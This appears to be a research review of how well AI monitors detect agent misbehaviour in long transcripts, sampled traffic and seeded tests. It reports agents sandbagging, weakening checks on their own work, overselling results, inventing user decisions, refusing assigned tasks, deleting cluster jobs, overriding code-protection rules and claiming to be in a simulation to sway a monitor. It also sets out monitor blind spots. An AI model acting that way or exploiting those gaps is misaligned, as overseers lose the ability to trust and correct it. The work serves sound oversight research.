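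But the ledger's instructions differed for each kind of violation, so the first model was told what to look for. The ordinary monitor had only a general instruction to find concerning behaviour, and its prompt stated that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious. That could easily explain why it did poorly on budget violations at every length.

Telling a monitor what to check can make it much more accurate, even on very short records. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked models whether an assistant had leaked another customer's data in a two-line exchange. In some cases the leaked value was obviously the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. Adding one sentence that told the models to check whether the value suited the field raised the average accuracy of seven models on a balanced test from 59% to 84%. A fair test of the ledger would therefore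 give the same specific rules to the ordinary monitor as it reads the whole transcript.

### Misses and paranoia can have the same cause

The two findings can be reconciled because a monitor that loses sensitivity must make more errors, and its criterion determines whether these are misses, false alarms or both. In the invented example above, if d′ falls from 3.3 to 2.3, misses rise to 40% if the false alarm rate stays at 2%, or false alarms rise to 15% if the hit rate stays at 90%. Martin and Roger adjusted their prompts to keep false alarms low, so a loss of sensitivity could show up only as misses. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues set no threshold, so scores for harmless cases could rise.

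However, lost sensitivity can't explain a gap below zero, because a monitor that missed the harmful action entirely would give both versions the same average score. Some negative gaps could be chance, since each combination of length, position and violation had only 20 transcripts. A consistent negative gap would mean that the violation somehow made a transcript look safer.

The studies also used different models and transcript lengths. The transcripts that confused Sonnet 4.5 were less than a tenth as long as those Martin and Roger used. The studies therefore don't show that monitors in general become more trusting or more suspicious as transcripts grow. The criterion probably depends on the model and the prompt, while the loss of sensitivity seems to be more general.

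Longer transcripts don't make every model less accurate. Xu placed the decisive fact in the middle of artificial agent sessions and lengthened them from 2 turns to 64. The models also received a second run and a rule for comparing the two. Two of the seven models lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. All seven are older models, and their results on short sessions didn't predict which would decline.

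### Reading a transcript in pieces

Dividing the transcript is a simpler remedy than a ledger. One small experiment tested this on 293 harmless transcripts and 260 in which an agent deliberately underperformed (sandbagging), none longer than 150,000 tokens. The transcripts came from METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the dataset so that others could measure how accurate monitors are. GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript from 0 to 100, first as a whole and then in chunks of 20 messages. For the second method, the highest chunk score was the final score.

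At a threshold of 50, the chunked monitor recovered many of the cases that the whole-transcript monitor had missed:

| Kind of sandbagging | Share of missed cases recovered |
|---|---|
| Solving only part of the problem | about 93% |
| Imitating a weaker model | about 86% |
| Refusing to do the work | about 45% |

The monitor raised no false alarms on the 293 harmless transcripts, so its actual false alarm rate was probably below about 1%. Chunking is therefore unlikely to have simply made the monitor flag more transcripts of every kind.

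Chunking gives the monitor more attempts as well as shorter texts, and either could produce the gain. An experimenter could separate the two effects by having the monitor read the whole transcript as many times as there are chunks and keeping the highest score. If that caught just as many cases, the gain would be due to the extra attempts, not the shorter texts.

Neither version caught any of the 53 transcripts in which the agent reasoned about irrelevant parts of the task, or any of the 17 in which it gave up despite having resources left. The monitor scored all of them near zero. For refusals, both versions did better on longer transcripts than on shorter ones, so some of the misses came from the kind of behaviour and not from the transcript's length. Chunking can also miss evidence that is spread out, because a chunk that looks harmless by itself may not be harmless in light of an earlier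 one.

### Newer models

The strongest models in these tests date from early 2026, but newer ones still have difficulty picking out what matters in a long record. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. In one part of the benchmark, drawn from 100 real coding sessions, the monitor had to identify a decision that the user would want to check, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The right answer came from the user's later complaint, which the monitor didn't see. No model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures.

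Sun and colleagues also tried organising the record before the monitor read it. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, grouped each request with the actions and replies that followed and kept links to the original text. In the real sessions, this improved all three scores for seven of the eight models. Sonnet 5's scores rose from 0.38–0.48 to 0.48–0.60. This is better evidence than the ledger experiment that organising a record helps, because the rules didn't reveal which decision to look for. But the decisions weren't necessarily misbehaviour, so the scores don't measure how often monitors catch misbehaviour.

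Newer models can also fail as monitors by refusing to answer. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged individual steps taken by agents, some of which were secretly pursuing a harmful side task. For one agent, the model refused to judge about half of the harmful steps and about 5% of the harmless ones. With refusals counted as "not flagged", its AUROC was at or below chance.

Yet treating those refusals as flags, and ignoring the scores, gives a hit rate of 50%, a false alarm rate of 5% and a d′ of about 1.6. A refusal, like a lapse of attention, returns no judgement. But the standard model assumes that human lapses are equally likely on targets and non-targets, whereas these refusals were ten times as common on targets. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved similarly in the paranoia study, refusing to judge at least 80% of transcripts at every length when the violation was a set of payments that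 together broke a limit. Developers should therefore count refusals separately and send them to a reviewer.

In *Telling FIBS*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave the maximum score of 100 so often that, for some agents, no threshold produced a low false alarm rate.

The evidence about transcript length is weaker for newer models. In the Anthropic test described at the start, the company's current monitor still caught fewer attacks when they followed a long stretch of harmless activity, but the test had only 20 attack transcripts.

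### Transcript length and time on watch

These results may not be comparable to the vigilance decrement in people. A language model doesn't tire, and Mao sees no obvious counterpart to the human effect in a model that keeps no state between calls.

The pattern of misses differs too. Someone whose vigilance is declining should do worst at the end of a watch, but Martin and Roger's monitors did worst in the middle of a transcript. This is more like memory for a long list, where people recall the first and last items most easily. Dividing a transcript into chunks works because it shortens the prompt, not because it gives the monitor a rest.

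A better comparison is with how language models perform on other long inputs. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) gave 18 models simple tasks, such as copying a series of repeated words, and varied only the length of the input. Performance fell as the input grew, often unevenly. A web article also titled *Context Rot* describes experiments by Du and colleagues in which performance fell even when the added text was only blank space. At least some of the decline in monitors may therefore have nothing to do with misbehaviour or its rarity.

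Longer records can also make detection easier. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, GPT-5 tended to judge agents more accurately when they had written longer reasoning. The agent being judged wrote that extra text, so it could contain evidence, unlike harmless activity added by an experimenter.

### Separating length, position and rarity

Adding harmless activity to a transcript changes several things at once. A 500-token action makes up 2.5% of a 20,000-token transcript but only 0.06% of an 820,000-token one. The action also moves to a new position, and the monitor has more harmless events to check, some of which may look suspicious.

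The paranoia study has this problem at the same transcript length where it reports a change. For three of the four kinds of violation, added material made up 2% to 36% of the text in transcripts of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, but nearly half in the next length group. For the fourth kind, payments that broke a limit, the added share never exceeded 10%, yet Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap still collapsed. The added share can't explain that collapse, but the longer transcripts may have differed in other ways.

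Comparisons between natural transcripts are also confounded. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that seven models were less likely to find the decisive error in a failed agent run when the run was longer. But longer runs also contained more minor errors that a model could mistake for the decisive one. In a sample of 50 runs, each had one decisive error among an average of 7.6 errors. A model guessing a step at random would also do worse on a longer run, because there are more steps to choose from.

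An experiment could separate these causes by starting from the same harmful actions and changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Keep the same | More misses would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Add blank filler before the action | Agent activity, distance from the end | Length itself |
| Move the action within the transcript | Total length, all other text | Position |
| Replace blank filler with harmless agent activity | Length, position | Competing activity |
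| Reduce the number of harmful actions | Length, surrounding activity | Rarity, after the correction below |

The last comparison needs a correction because a transcript with more harmful actions gives the monitor more chances to catch one. By the formula given earlier for repeated checks, a monitor that catches 30% of single harmful actions should flag 76% of transcripts that contain four, if each catch is independent of the others. Only a hit rate clearly above 76% would suggest that harmful actions are easier to notice when they are more common. The actions would also have to be spread over similar positions in the transcripts, or the comparison would again mix the effects of rarity and position.

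As in the experiment proposed for prevalence, the monitor should give scores. Each version also needs a harmless counterpart of the same length, and there should be a short version containing only the action and the context needed to understand it. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of baseline for tests of agents on long tasks. Peng and colleagues predict success on the whole task from success on matched short stages, then take the logarithm of predicted success divided by actual success. For a monitor that catches 90% of actions in the short version and 45% in the long one, the result would be ln 2, or about 0.69. They stress that such a number measures a shortfall without explaining it, so the other comparisons are still necessary.

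After each miss, the experimenter could also ask the monitor what the agent did at that step. A correct answer would show that the monitor can find the action when told where to look, so the original miss came from its search or its judgement. If it answers wrongly, that would suggest it can't reliably retrieve the action from so much text.

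## What real deployments show, and why misses are hard to count

In a controlled test, the experimenter knows which transcripts are bad and can count how many the monitor misses. Nobody has a full list of the bad transcripts in real traffic, so developers who monitor their deployed agents learn much more about false alarms than about misses.

### Misbehaviour in 8,600 coding sessions

A 2026 study searched 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for two kinds of misbehaviour, overselling and monitor evasion. The sessions came from the research team's own work and from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of open-source developers' sessions. An agent oversells when it leads the user to believe that its work is more complete or better tested than the transcript shows. It evades monitoring when it weakens a check on its own work without permission. The team counted a case as severe if it was flagrant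 or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live.

The study found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In one case, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up all sixteen choices and recorded them as the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

These rates are consistent with the earlier estimate that serious misbehaviour affects well under 1% of traffic, because "severe" here includes behaviour less serious than sabotage or breaking into outside systems. The rates also depend on how many sessions had review rules to break. Many had none, and one user whose sessions had explicit rules accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases.

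The judge was Claude Opus 5, which used a long rubric for each behaviour. The team tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read the cases flagged as severe, and compared the verdicts with a small set of transcripts they had labelled by hand. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol make the best case against every severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it, and they reviewed the disagreements themselves.

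Most of this checking could find false alarms but not misses, because the second model read only sessions that the judge had already flagged as severe. The hand-labelled set could reveal misses, but the team says only that it was small.

The effect of both kinds of error on a published rate is easy to calculate. If the judge has a hit rate H and a false alarm rate F, then

true prevalence = (share flagged − F) / (H − F)

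Suppose the judge flags 1.9% of sessions. If it catches half of the true cases and raises no false alarms, the true prevalence is 3.8%. If it catches 90% but wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, the true prevalence is 1.0%. Removing false alarms was therefore worthwhile, but it makes the published rates look more like a minimum than a best estimate.

The team also found that omissions were harder to catch than actions. If an agent calls its code ready to merge without running a required review, the judge has no suspicious command to quote and has to search the whole transcript to confirm that the review is missing. For similar reasons, the team didn't try to measure laziness.

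### What AI companies have published

GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about offline monitoring of their own agents. Both test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to show what a misaligned model might do. OpenAI also reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently.

Anthropic has disclosed more about its monitoring coverage and its failures. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the monitor that reads prompts sees roughly half of the text from common agent software at some point. The blog says the cybersecurity incidents occurred in traffic that this monitor samples at only 0.2%. At that rate, the monitor has about an 18% chance of reading any part of a 100-exchange session. The chance is higher for longer sessions, but the monitor also has to sample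 an exchange late enough to show the harm.

In September, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught three of the four incidents if it had run them on the transcripts. It tried the offline monitor and "auto mode", a classifier in its coding product that checks each action before it runs.

| Model in the incident | Offline monitor | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
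| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident | Would have blocked 7% |

When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the offline monitor's flag rate rose from about 1% to about 50%. The monitor could evidently recognise the actions as harmful, but the agent's claim to be in a simulation changed the monitor's verdict. Reasoning helped in the research model's case, because the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't eventually noticed the harm and written about it. Hiding an agent's reasoning from the monitor would therefore fix the first failure but probably make the monitor miss incidents like the second.

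Anthropic's newest blocking monitors catch these behaviours reliably, but Anthropic built them in response to the incidents, so this is a weak test. Three incidents are also too few to estimate a hit rate, and they exclude any that nobody found.

### How misses come to light

Reviewers can count a monitor's true and false flags by reading them, but the misses are among the unflagged transcripts, which hardly anyone reads. Reading a random sample of those to find misses is impractical when misbehaviour is rare. If one transcript in 10,000 is bad and the monitor misses half of the bad ones, about one in 20,000 unflagged transcripts is a miss. A team that reads 50 a week would need nearly eight years to expect to find one.

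Developers therefore tend to discover undetected misbehaviour through the damage it causes, or while looking for something else. In one case in the August report, an agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. No monitor covered the agent, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone.

Anthropic began searching for the cybersecurity incidents on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. But the search had covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet, and it had missed some others. Staff noticed the missed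 transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

A broken detector can also make traffic look harmless. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting switched off the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests for about 50,000 contractors who help train Anthropic's models. It also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged. Nobody noticed for eleven months and about 133 million exchanges, since harmless traffic also produces no flags. A later scan flagged 62 transcripts that weren't from authorised attack tests, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them.

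The unmonitored cluster agent and the disabled classifiers are failures of coverage, because no model read the material and wrongly cleared it. They don't show whether monitors see what they expect. The Mythos 5 replay is much better evidence on that question, because the monitor had the transcript.

### Agreement with employees

OpenAI's figure seems to be direct evidence about misses, because employees' reports don't depend on the monitor. But GovAI objects that the monitor's agreement with employees is weak evidence if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

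Suppose 100 transcripts contain misbehaviour, which is obvious in 50 and subtle in the other 50. The monitor flags all 50 obvious cases and 10 subtle ones, while employees report 25 cases, all obvious. The monitor has then flagged every case that employees reported but missed 40 of the 100.

Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Applied to monitoring, the estimate is

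total bad transcripts ≈ (found by monitor × found by employees) / found by both

In the example, this gives 60 × 25 / 25 = 60, which is the number the monitor caught, so the estimated number of misses is zero. The formula assumes that the cases employees notice are no easier for the monitor to catch than any others. That is very unlikely here, since a plain statement of bad intent or a deleted database would be easy for both to catch.

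Employees' reports would be more informative if they came from people who had investigated randomly chosen work in depth, or if the company published the cases so that outsiders could judge how subtle they were. It would also be informative if the monitor had failed to flag a reported case, because that would show it missed something a person noticed.

### What seeded test cases can establish

The alternative is to place known examples of misbehaviour in the monitored stream and count how many the monitor catches. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for false alarms. If the monitor catches all of n independent examples, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is

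q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Three hundred examples without a miss therefore bound the miss rate at about 1%. A single miss among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. Small tests leave much more uncertainty. Anthropic's monitor caught five attacks out of five, but its true miss rate could still have been as high as 45%. The filter behind it surfaced four of the five, so its miss rate could have been as high as 66%.

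The examples also have to be independent. If a developer writes ten attacks and makes 30 slightly different versions of each, the monitor may catch every version of an attack or miss them all. In the worst case, the 300 examples count as ten, and the bound is about 26%. Another study of real coding sessions found that misalignment persisted across neighbouring sessions in the same software project, so copying many seeds from a few projects would also make the bound look tighter than it is.

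Even 300 independent examples bound the miss rate only for misbehaviour that resembles them. Suppose the examples represent 70% of the misbehaviour that occurs, and the monitor misses 1% of that 70%. The overall miss rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to about 31%, depending on how the monitor handles the other 30%. More examples of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range. A developer would have to add new kinds of misbehaviour, with about 300 examples of each to get a 1% bound for that kind.

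Realistic examples are scarce, though METR's *MALT* dataset (2025) contains 10,919 labelled agent transcripts. A company can also use its own incidents as seeds, as Anthropic did when it replayed the cybersecurity transcripts, but this tests only for failures that are already known.

It also matters where the seeds enter. A bad transcript has to pass through several stages before anyone acts on it:

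share acted on = share read × share flagged × share kept by the filter × share escalated

A hypothetical pipeline reads 50% of transcripts, flags 90% of the bad ones it reads, keeps 80% of those flags and escalates 90% of what remains. It therefore escalates about 32% of all bad transcripts. A test that gives seeded bad transcripts directly to the monitor would measure a 90% detection rate, and a test that also follows them through to escalation would measure a 65% escalation rate.

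Companies that followed GovAI's recommendations would publish most of the numbers needed for this calculation. They would report the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. They would also report the delay between an attack and its detection, because a monitor that eventually catches everything can still be too late. GovAI also asks that the synthetic attacks resemble what a misaligned model might really do.

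### Fake weapons in real bags

Airports have used seeded test cases for decades. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener marks the item or clears the bag, the software shows that the threat was artificial. Managers get a hit rate for real working conditions, and screeners get practice with objects they would otherwise almost never see.

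Adding artificial weapons means that screeners see weapons more often, and experiments on screeners suggest that this alone makes them more willing to report one. The measured hit rate may therefore be higher than it would be without the test. Seeding wouldn't have this effect on most AI monitors. If a monitor reads each transcript in a fresh call, seeding measures its performance without changing it, provided that the seeds look like real transcripts.

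The method has the same limits in both cases. A projected image tests only the person at the screen, and only on the kinds of weapon in the image library. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock weapons or explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Some testers carried the items on their bodies, where bag X-rays couldn't have revealed them. One set off a metal detector, but the officer who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

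Undercover tests match what GovAI wants from AI companies, because they follow a threat from the entrance to the final decision. But they are expensive, and 70 attempts are too few to measure performance on many kinds of threat. The two methods work best together, with cheap seeds to measure the monitor precisely and a few full exercises to find gaps between the stages. Anthropic has tried something close to a full exercise, in which a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking its monitoring pipeline. The employee found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

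### The person who reads the alert

The officer who missed the taped explosive had a correct alarm to act on. People who review an AI monitor's alerts can fail in the same way. Most alerts about rare misbehaviour are false, so reviewers are also looking for rare targets, which people tend to miss. If a monitor flags 90% of bad transcripts and reviewers wrongly dismiss 30% of those, the monitor and reviewers together catch 63%.

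Feedback probably makes this worse, as it did in the experiments on people, because a reviewer who dismisses a bad transcript may never learn it was bad.

People also check less when they trust an automated system. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at catching these misses if the system's reliability had stayed constant than if it had kept changing. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught the misses easily. In 2010, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research and concluded that this complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, affects experts as well as novices, and doesn't go away with simple practice.

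Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguishes *reliance*, assuming that all is well when the system is silent, from *compliance*, acting when it raises an alert. A monitor that seems to catch everything encourages reliance, so engineers may become complacent and stop reading their agents' work closely. If most of its alerts are false, compliance falls, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The same monitor can have both effects when reviewers spend all day reading mostly false alerts that the engineers never see.

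There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 about how people review AI alerts. In the most direct example, mentioned earlier, some Anthropic staff dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments, the practice tasks on which models learn. By the spring of 2026, these tasks were going wrong faster than staff could filter or fix them, and because of the dismissals, flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

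Rarity may not have been the main reason for the dismissals. During a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix for problems, so faults were fairly common. Heavy workload or loose criteria may be better explanations. Anthropic hasn't said how many correct flags its reviewers dismissed. Judging a practice task also differs from judging an agent's transcript.

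Other examples involve people supervising agents without alerts. Webull carries a report that Claude agents at Anthropic refused parts of an assigned task and that their operators didn't notice until a manual review three days later. In the study of 8,600 coding sessions, one agent repeatedly overrode the rules protecting a project's main code, and the user kept asking for more changes. The transcript doesn't show whether the user missed the overrides or noticed them and found them convenient, so a user's silence is poor evidence that an agent behaved well.

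No published experiment seems to have measured how often reviewers dismiss correct alerts about agent transcripts. A company could measure this by letting seeded attacks reach its reviewers without telling them which transcripts are seeds. If five of the 50 transcripts that Anthropic's reviewers read each week were seeds, reviewing 300 seeds would take 60 weeks. Seeds would also make up a tenth of what the reviewers read, which might make them more willing to escalate, and the company would have to continue seeding to keep that benefit.
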